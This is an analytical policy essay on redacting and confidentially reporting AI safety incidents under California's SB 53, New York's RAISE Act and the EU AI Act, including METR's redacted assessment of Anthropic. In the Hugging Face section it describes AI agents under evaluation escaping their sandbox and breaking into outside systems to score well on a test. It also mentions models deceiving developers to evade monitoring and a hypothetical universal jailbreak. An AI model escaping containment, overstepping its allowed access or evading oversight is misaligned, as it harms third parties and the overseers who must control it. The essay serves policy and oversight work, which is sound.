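California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already regulates redactions in some AI safety documents. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to publish a report with each new model, and the largest of these developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Section 22757.12(f) lets developers redact these documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law.

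The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version and keep the removed text for five years. A compliant notice might read: "Two paragraphs removed. They contain inputs that defeat the filter. Reason: public safety." This is much better than a black bar because readers can judge whether the reason fits what was removed. They would have grounds to object, for example, if a company cited public safety for removing the size of its safety team.

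But the developer must describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it can withhold part of the description too. The trade-secrets ground is also much broader than anything in section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act. A California developer can remove a passage that would be useless to an attacker if a competitor would profit from it.

Subdivision (f) doesn't require the developer to show the full text to anyone. Keeping it for five years does make a later check possible, presumably by the state's Attorney General, who enforces the law. Five years would have been long enough for Erwin, where the spill became public after 13 months. It would have been too short for Oconee, where officials were still approving redactions in 2024 in a dispute about a danger the NRC had known about since 2006.

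The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. This may matter more than the redaction rule. A company that published "the filter passed our tests" but redacted "after we dropped the two it failed" could be in violation even if it labelled the redaction correctly.

The rule wouldn't apply to the developer's report in the example, because the developer isn't publishing it to comply with that section. In California, reports of the most serious incidents go to a state office and are exempt from public records requests. A law on degraded safeguards could still borrow the rule's wording. Preferably, it would either omit trade secrets as a reason for redaction or require a separate label for commercial redactions, so that readers don't mistake them for security ones.

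### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

A dispute over redactions in November 2026 showed how much it matters who controls them, though it concerned the pace of AI research rather than a weakened safeguard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

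Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. METR could publish this notice because it had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic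 progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed, a difficulty that California's "to the extent permitted" wording allows for.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pip White, who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, later said the material was also highly commercially sensitive. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

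The explanation combines Anthropic's interest in keeping trade secrets with a possible public interest in not helping its rivals go faster. Slower progress could benefit everyone if rapid AI development is dangerous, and Anthropic's chief executive has publicly called on companies to slow down. A reader can't tell which cuts serve which purpose. Stronger evidence that AI research is accelerating is also probably more useful to a rival, so the argument favors withholding the evidence the public most needs to see.

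An outside reader could still conclude a fair amount. METR published its analysis of benchmark scores, which found that Anthropic's rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, all above 1, so the public evidence supports some acceleration, though not much at the bottom of the range. Anthropic also let METR include results from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump. The added results make that argument much harder to defend.

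But readers can do little to check the 80% figure or judge whether the acceleration will continue, because the details on bottlenecks and forecasts are missing. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not all support the same conclusion.

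Rewording can also hide information, and readers can't see the omission as they can with a blacked-out passage. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic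 risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What an independent reader can certify

If the public can't see the missing text, someone else can read it and report on the redactions. METR did this in 2025 for an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on four matters, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out:

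- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much of it.
- **Justification:** whether the stated reasons are sound.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction affects a point on which the reviewer disagrees with the report.

METR found that the redactions were small, that the stated reasons for them (preventing misuse and protecting commercial information) were fair, and that the published version marked each one where it occurred. These marks let readers trust that the unmarked passages are complete. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted material about how much its models differed in capability, and the final report included more on this.

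Access to the full text also exposed an error. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, which a reader of only the redacted version would have had no reason to do, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

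This kind of certificate has limits. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models, and it had managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers. A reviewer may also approve the redactions without assessing whether the company should have included other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a report that had no redactions to assess but relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR didn't review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

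The terms of access also matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. This is reassuring about that review, but a reader who sees only published reviews can't know whether a company has ever vetoed one, unless the reviewer is free to say so.

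The NRC's task force learned from its difficulties with the National Academy of Sciences. Cyr and Reyes advised that, before the work starts, both sides should agree in writing on who controls the public version and how they will settle disagreements, perhaps with an outside mediator. METR's November agreement covered the first point by giving Anthropic the final say on redactions, though METR could publicise cuts it disagreed with. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An AI law could reduce that pressure by letting a regulator decide disputed cuts and guaranteeing the reviewer's right to describe them.

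### The three findings at three levels

Suppose the report in the example comes out on 31 March, with the jailbreak still open. Suppose too that a staff error caused the gap in weight security, that the access records show no intruder, and that a failed update caused the filter outage. The public version could take any of these forms:

| | Light: technique removed | Medium: component and cause removed too | Heavy: company, dates and severity removed too |
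|---|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreak** | Developer A's biological-misuse filter has a universal jailbreak. High severity. Found 1 March; one repair has failed. | One of Developer A's safeguards has a weakness. High severity. Found 1 March; one repair has failed. | A developer is repairing a safeguard. |
| **Weights gap** | A staff error left an access control on Developer A's model weights with the wrong settings for three weeks. Fixed 2 March; no sign of an intruder. | One of Developer A's safeguards was too weak for three weeks. Fixed 2 March; no sign of harm. | A developer has repaired a safeguard. |
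| **Filter outage** | A failed update switched off one of Developer A's misuse filters for three hours in February. | One of Developer A's safeguards was off for three hours in February. | A developer has repaired a safeguard. |

An attacker who reads the light version learns that the biological filter can be beaten and that the first repair didn't work, but not how to beat it. The other two entries don't help him because both weaknesses are closed. A rival developer learns to check its own access settings, to test what its filters do when an update fails, and to test its biological filter, though not what to try. A citizen learns that the company has left a serious weakness open for a month and that it left its most valuable files exposed for three weeks, and can compare this with what the company had said about its safeguards.

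The medium version hides nearly everything the rival could act on, but little additional information that would help the attacker, who would probably have tried the biological filter anyway. The citizen can still see how slow the company was, but can't tell whether the unfixed weakness involves pathogens or spam, and has to rely on a severity rating that the company may have assigned itself.

Readers learn nothing useful from the heavily redacted version. Its entries for the weights gap and the outage are identical, so readers can't distinguish three weeks of exposed weights from a three-hour fault.

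Light redaction is therefore the right default, since removing the component from a report hurts other developers and the public more than it hurts attackers. The exceptions are components specific enough to give attackers a hint, and weaknesses such as the weights gap while they are still open. Naming the access control on 1 March could have led an intruder straight to it, but the developer had corrected the setting by the time any public report was due.

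### Different detail for different readers

Even the lightly redacted version omits the fact about the jailbreak that the rival most needs. Publishing that fact would also reveal it to attackers, so several recent proposals would give different readers different amounts of detail.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has instead started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and the team publishes its evidence and conclusions.

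On 4 December, White refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted METR report. The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the redacted material, but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz likewise thinks that Congress should see the full report and should subpoena Anthropic to get it.

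Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's stated reason is that rivals could use the information, but a confidential copy wouldn't reach them unless somebody leaked it. The company may well fear a leak, though White's letter doesn't mention one. If so, the committee could read the report in a supervised room, much as the NRC lets some outsiders see Safeguards Information on its premises.

A more basic objection is that private access doesn't help a field learn. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone must rely on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks the science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is too immature for evaluators to just verify a company's claims, because nobody has settled what a good claim looks like.

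Her objection applies strongly to METR's November assessment, in which experts had to weigh ambiguous evidence. It applies less to a jailbreak, because an evaluator can run the reported technique a few hundred times and publish the percentage of attempts that worked. Readers can understand that result without seeing the inputs, but they need to know how the evaluator chose the variations and what counted as a success, so the public version should keep those details.

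In the example, the developer could prepare three versions from one master text. The regulator and an independent evaluator would get the full text, other developers would get a confidential version that names the kind of input the filter fails to catch, and the public would get the light version. The same editor should prepare all three, because differences between versions can reveal what the cuts were meant to hide. The NRC's task force also warned that a fact released in one document becomes extremely difficult to withhold in another.

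The confidential version would go to several companies, so the developer should assume it will leak eventually and should leave out the working inputs. An evaluator could test the technique on the rivals' models and send the inputs only to companies whose models fail. Dziemian and colleagues shared the attacks from their competition in much the same way.

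## Reports that only the regulator sees

In the earlier example, the regulator reads the full report and the public reads a redacted one. Under regulator-only reporting, the public gets no version of the report. California's SB 53 already works this way for the most serious AI incidents, and the European Union's AI Act is similar. The first major test of both laws came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

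### What developers in California must report

The duty falls on any *frontier developer*, meaning one that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It must report every *critical safety incident*. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
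2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or expert-level help with a biological weapon.

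The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be the police, so the most urgent warnings may not go to the office first.

Developers file through an online portal that belongs to the state's cybersecurity centre. Members of the public can use it too, and Cal OES promises both groups confidentiality on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The portal has to ask only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. A nuclear plant's report on a corroded barrier has to be far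 more detailed.

Section 22757.13, as published by CounselStack, exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act. A journalist therefore can't get one through a records request, though the developer can still publish its own account. The exemption is hard to justify for a report with only the four required items, because a date and a plain statement would rarely help an attacker. It makes more sense for the longer reports that a developer might volunteer or a stronger law might require.

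The office or the Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list of recipients doesn't include other developers, or companies that the incident has harmed.

A separate channel covers models that a company uses internally. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries, and the clause that allows the state to share incident reports doesn't mention them.

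From 1 January 2027 the office must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law doesn't exempt the annual report from public records requests, so the public should be able to read it.

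The state may eventually receive less than this. The office can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's, even if that rule doesn't require companies to report anything to California. A developer that declared that it intended to follow the federal rule could then comply by reporting only to the federal government.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. An event that falls outside one definition therefore falls outside all three. New York's deadline is shorter than California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. The shorter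 deadline makes reports arrive sooner, but they still cover only the same few disasters.

Arnold and Llerena also object that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' internal-use assessments, citing Illinois as their example. They think such information is much less useful if it stays within a state agency.

Two articles of the EU AI Act require reports of *serious incidents*. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, report to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 73 covers *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants, and those reports go to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm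 to property or the environment.

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice does set deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives two of them, five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also allows two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. In November 2025 the Commission added a reporting template and guidance on what to include.

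Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and public security, ask only for data they strictly need, store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission and EU countries can share the information with governments outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements.

| | California's SB 53 | EU general-purpose models (Article 55) | EU high-risk systems (Article 73) |
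|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Death, injury or catastrophic harm of specified kinds; a model's dangerous deception of its developer | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office | National authority |
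| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public records requests | Article 78 | Article 78 |
| **Publication** | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No duty to publish individual reports | No duty to publish individual reports |

The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million.

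### Whether a developer must report an unused weakness

Neither California nor the EU requires a report when a weakened safeguard has caused no harm, so neither would require one for any of the three findings in the earlier example. California's clause on deception doesn't change this, because it covers a model deceiving its developer, not people jailbreaking a model.

Small changes to the example show where each duty begins:

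| Situation | Reportable in California? | Reportable to the EU AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreak with no known use** | No | No |
| **Jailbreak that helps someone kill ten people** | Probably not, because the catastrophic threshold is more than 50 | Yes, within 10 days under the Code |
| **Weights gap with no intruder** | No | No |
| **Theft of the weights, with nobody hurt yet** | No | Probably, within 5 days under the Code |
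| **Three-hour filter outage with no known harm** | No | No |

As the table shows, if someone stole a leading model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to tell California until somebody had died or been injured. By then the thief could have been using the model for months, and it would be too late for the state to warn anyone.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required that report. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, lists any unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was injured. Loss of control counted if it caused someone financial loss or property damage. The draft would also have required developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use.

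By September, legislators had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. According to the second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", made the internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Even the July draft wouldn't have covered an open jailbreak or a gap in the security of model weights that no intruder had used, because it applied only to events that had already happened.

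The EU's Code of Practice comes slightly closer to covering unused weaknesses. Companies that follow it are expected to take *near misses* into account when they identify risks, and to reassess their safety plans if near misses suggest the risks have become unacceptable. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, and that the Code's reporting duty covers only serious incidents. A developer that follows the Code should therefore have a record of its near misses, but it doesn't have to send that record to the AI Office as an incident report.

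### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack. Arnold and Llerena explain that the researchers had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, because they would have spoiled the measurement. The researchers relied on a *sandbox*, a computing environment without internet access, to contain the agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. They exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape the sandbox, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get material that would help them score well on the test.

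Hugging Face was the first to tell the public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials over a weekend. The company had already fixed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens. It didn't yet know which AI model had powered the attack.

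Hugging Face also wrote in the post that the safeguards on commercial AI models had blocked its analysis of the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to use a downloadable model on its own computers instead, and it advised other defenders to have one ready. If the company had only reported this confidentially to a state office, other companies would have had to discover the problem during their own emergencies.

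On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had caused the Hugging Face breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Four days later Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

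### What the regulators did

California's reporting system contributed little, because the state said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to Arnold and Llerena's July analysis, three of the law's four reporting categories require physical injury or catastrophic harm. The break-in had caused neither, which helps explain the state's position.

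Only the category for deception was left. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or simply used every available means to solve the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, though not an attack on a real company. The last condition was the hardest to meet, because limited damage to one company doesn't clearly demonstrate a greater risk of mass death or a billion-dollar loss. Arnold and Llerena object that a regulator often can't judge such conditions without the information a report is supposed to provide.

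The July 2025 draft would probably have covered the break-in. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and hire forensic specialists, so it could have argued that OpenAI's loss of control had damaged its property. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called the omission a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it in August.

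OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but might not require one for similar incidents in future. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy institute cep, is more doubtful that the Act required it, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model goes on the market and Article 55 applies to developers of models already on the market. OpenAI has said that an unreleased model was chiefly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Whether the Act required the report may therefore depend on what each model did, which outsiders can't easily check.

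The public knows that OpenAI filed this report, but not what it wrote. For another incident, news accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report at all. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about OpenAI agents' takeover of a dormant German wiki. The Commission wouldn't give the date, which matters because the law requires reports without undue delay. About ten days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki incident. Either one account is wrong or the outlets mean different things by "report". A public list of filings, with only the company, the incident and the date, would show whether OpenAI had reported the wiki incident without helping an attacker.

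Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews story in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said such requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but she didn't name the companies.

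California's Attorney General has since subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it over the break-in, using powers that don't depend on an SB 53 report. METR has also published an investigation.

The different channels had given the public very different amounts of information by mid-October:

| Channel | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| **Hugging Face's post** | What the intruder reached, what the company had repaired and what users should do |
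| **OpenAI's statements** | That OpenAI's models were responsible and had escaped a test |
| **EU AI Office** | That OpenAI had filed a report and the AI Office wanted more information |
| **California's Office of Emergency Services** | Nothing about the incident itself, which the state said fell below the threshold |

Nearly everything useful came from the companies' own publications. The confidential channels may still have worked, since informing the public isn't their purpose. But if Hugging Face had stayed silent and OpenAI had told only the AI Office, the public might have learned nothing.

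### The case for keeping reports with the regulator

Companies may be more candid with a regulator if their reports can't end up in a newspaper. A developer could admit that it doesn't know the cause of an incident, or describe an employee's mistake, without worrying about losing customers or hurting its share price. The Code of Practice also offers some reassurance, as it recognises that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing".

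The limited evidence from 2026 suggests that confidentiality isn't enough to make companies candid. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv found that OpenAI had not formally reported this to the AI Office, although the office would have kept the report confidential. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI's account is right, the law may not have required a report, but the company might have filed one anyway if confidentiality had made it more candid.

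Nuclear plants also show that companies can be fairly candid in public. Plant operators publish the causes of their safety failures because the law lists what each report must contain and NRC inspectors can check the reports. Even so, FirstEnergy gave the NRC inaccurate information about the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. An AI developer that expects nobody to check its report has less reason to be thorough, whether or not the report is secret.

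A clearer advantage of confidentiality is speed. A company can send a regulator a rough account on the first day and correct it later, whereas a mistaken public statement can frighten customers or mislead investors. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a simple notice while the company deals with an incident, followed by a fuller report. California's deadline is too long to secure this advantage. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role five days after Hugging Face's post, while SB 53 would have allowed 15 days from discovery for a confidential report, had the incident qualified.

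Secrecy also keeps a working technique away from attackers, but light redaction does the same, so this is a weak reason to withhold the rest of the report.

### A file of open weaknesses

A regulator's reports of unfixed weaknesses would be valuable to attackers. Someone who broke into the regulator might find every developer's weaknesses, rather than those of a single developer.

In January 2024 an intruder got into a system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) kept chemical plants' vulnerability assessments and site security plans. The agency had encrypted the files and found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data, but it still had to tell companies that someone might have seen the documents. An AI regulator should plan on suffering a similar intrusion, since even an agency that specialises in cybersecurity had one.

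The best protection is to keep most of the dangerous information out of the file. The four items California requires wouldn't give a thief a working jailbreak. A regulator needs the technique to test a repair, but it doesn't need to store it on the same system as the report. The developer could keep the inputs on its own computers and let the regulator's testers run them there. The testers would still need to bring their own variations.

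If the regulator does keep a copy, it can store the copy on an isolated computer, as people who handle Safeguards Information do. This would be less of a burden for the regulator than for a developer's engineers, because the regulator needs the technique only for occasional tests.

A regulator can also limit what a leak would expose by deleting each jailbreak technique once developers have fixed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it receives 60 techniques a year and developers take 20 days to fix each one. It would then hold about three at a time (60 × 20 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.3), or about 33 if fixes took 200 days. Slow fixes therefore increase the number of techniques that could leak, as well as leaving the public at risk for longer. Without deletion, the regulator would hold 180 techniques after three years. Many would no longer work on their original targets, but some could still work on downloadable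 models.

Article 78 already requires European authorities to collect only the information they need, protect it and delete it afterwards. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to protect reports on internal use from unauthorised access. The law's reporting section doesn't repeat this requirement for reports of critical safety incidents, and it sets no date for deleting either kind of report. A law that required reports of open weaknesses should require the recipient to protect them from unauthorised access and should set a date for deleting them.

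These precautions make the objection manageable for jailbreaks. They matter even more for a gap in weight security, where an intruder who knew the location of the wrong setting could use it to reach the model itself. But a developer can usually correct a setting within a day or two, so it can tell the regulator immediately that a gap exists and leave out the location until the setting is fixed.

### When the regulator does nothing

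The regulator may also fail to act on a report. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports, but its reporting section doesn't require the office to investigate, test a repair or answer the person who reported the problem. The section also doesn't let the office order a fix. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay in an agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of collecting them and gets little of the benefit.

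The office is at least gaining some expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, lists the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years. One member of the report's writing group has since joined the office. A single specialist could do a lot with a few reports a year, but not with the number that would arrive if the law expanded to cover every degraded safeguard.

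More staff and stronger powers are the obvious remedy, though a legislature can grant powers without funding them. The public would also need a way to notice that the regulator had stopped working, which California's annual summary won't provide in its present form. It will cover only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, so the first summary could report no incidents for a period that includes the Hugging Face break-in. The NRC's totals are more informative because the agency also publishes how many inspections it carried out, so a reader can tell whether it looked for serious problems and found none or didn't look.

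California could publish five numbers each quarter without revealing any specific weakness: how many reports it had received, how many it had tested, how many weaknesses developers had fixed, how many were still open, and how long the oldest had been open. If the oldest had been open for 300 days, legislators would know to ask why, even without knowing which company it concerned.

The AI Office's investigation partly answers the objection. The office read what the companies sent, decided it wasn't enough and used its powers to ask for more. However, the break-ins were already public, and officials knew that journalists and politicians were watching. Outsiders can't tell whether the office would have pressed as hard over an incident that only it and OpenAI knew about.

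### Warnings to other developers

Regulator-only reporting could leave other developers worse off than publication would, because they might never hear of a weakness they share. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, leaving three rivals unwarned did nearly eight times as much harm as warning them privately. SB 53 makes it likely that other developers will go unwarned, since it doesn't list them among those who may receive a report.

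Arnold and Llerena propose giving the government the power to inform vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. The office's cybersecurity centre already pays for California's public bodies to join a similar network, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps state and local governments strengthen their defences. A short amendment could let the cybersecurity centre warn AI developers too.

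The warning can leave out the name of the developer whose filter failed first, since developers might object to competitors learning about their failures. Competitors need to know only what kind of input to test and how urgent the problem is. Some will guess which developer it was, but that would do the developer little commercial harm, and much less than a public report would.

Leaks are a bigger worry, because a warning to five companies may reach hundreds of employees, and one to every developer of a downloadable model would be very unlikely to stay secret for even a day. The regulator should therefore warn only developers whose models might have the weakness and who can do something about it. As with the confidential version of the developer's report, it can hold back the working inputs until a test shows that a rival needs them.

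Some warnings need to go to companies that don't make AI models. When Hugging Face published its post, it still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. It had told law enforcement, and OpenAI had records of its agents' activity. If both companies had been required to report promptly to one regulator, its staff could have compared the reports and put the companies in touch. OpenAI's month of silence over the Australian portal showed that the developer should still have the first duty to warn a victim, but a regulator could step in when a developer misses a case or delays.

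Borders complicate confidential reporting, because a jailbreak reported in California may also work on a model made in France. Article 78 lets the EU share confidential information with foreign authorities if it has an agreement with them. SB 53 allows California to send an incident report to the federal government, which could then warn other countries, but each extra step takes time.

The benefit of these reports depends on how soon they are due. Suppose a law required the developer in the example to report its universal jailbreak, found on 1 March 2027, and a rival needs ten days to fix the same weakness. With California's 15-day deadline, the regulator might receive the report on 16 March and warn the rival the next day, and the rival would finish on 27 March. With a 24-hour deadline, the regulator would receive the report on 2 March and the rival could finish by 13 March. A report written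 within 24 hours would be much rougher, but the rival's users would be exposed for two weeks less.

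## Who holds companies and regulators to account when reports are secret

With a 24-hour deadline, the regulator and the rival would hear about the jailbreak early, but nobody else could tell whether the developer had reported everything or whether the regulator had acted on the report. Holding either of them to account requires being able to know that something failed, judge the response, and impose a consequence if the response was poor. Anyone can try to do all three when a report is public, but when it is secret, a few people have to do them on everyone else's behalf.

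### Which facts accountability needs

To know that a safeguard failed, an outsider needs the company's name, the kind of safeguard, the date and some measure of the failure's severity. To judge the company's response, they also need to know when it found the problem, when its repair passed a test, and what it had told customers beforehand. Judging the regulator also requires knowing when it received the report and when it acted. Imposing a consequence requires the same facts and someone with the power to act on them, such as a judge who can order a change or a customer who can leave.

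The public doesn't need to know the attack technique to hold companies and regulators to account. A court might, for example if a company argued that nobody could have foreseen the jailbreak, but a judge can read such evidence under seal.

Secrecy damages accountability when it also covers names, dates and results, as it does for a failed mock attack on a nuclear plant. The NRC's system then depends on other people who can see the protected details to hold companies and regulators to account.

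### How protected details reach Congress

Section 147 doesn't allow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to withhold Safeguards Information (SGI) from authorised committees of Congress. The *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* (2012) shows how Congress receives it. On 14 August 2012 the NRC's chairman, Allison Macfarlane, wrote to Senator Barbara Boxer, who chaired the Senate committee that oversees the agency. She enclosed a public report on the 2011 inspections and an attachment that contained SGI and discussed each finding in detail. Macfarlane asked Boxer to share the attachment only with staff who needed to know its contents and had given fingerprints for a government criminal history check. Four other committee and subcommittee chairs received the same letter.

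Macfarlane also offered members of Congress the inspection reports on mock attacks at plants in their own state or district, including protected and classified versions. People who live near a plant can't find out whether its guards stopped the mock attackers, but under that offer their members of Congress could. A member could tell constituents that he had read the report, but not what it said. He could also question the NRC in private and vote on its budget. But he would have little political reason to study a technical report that he couldn't discuss in public.

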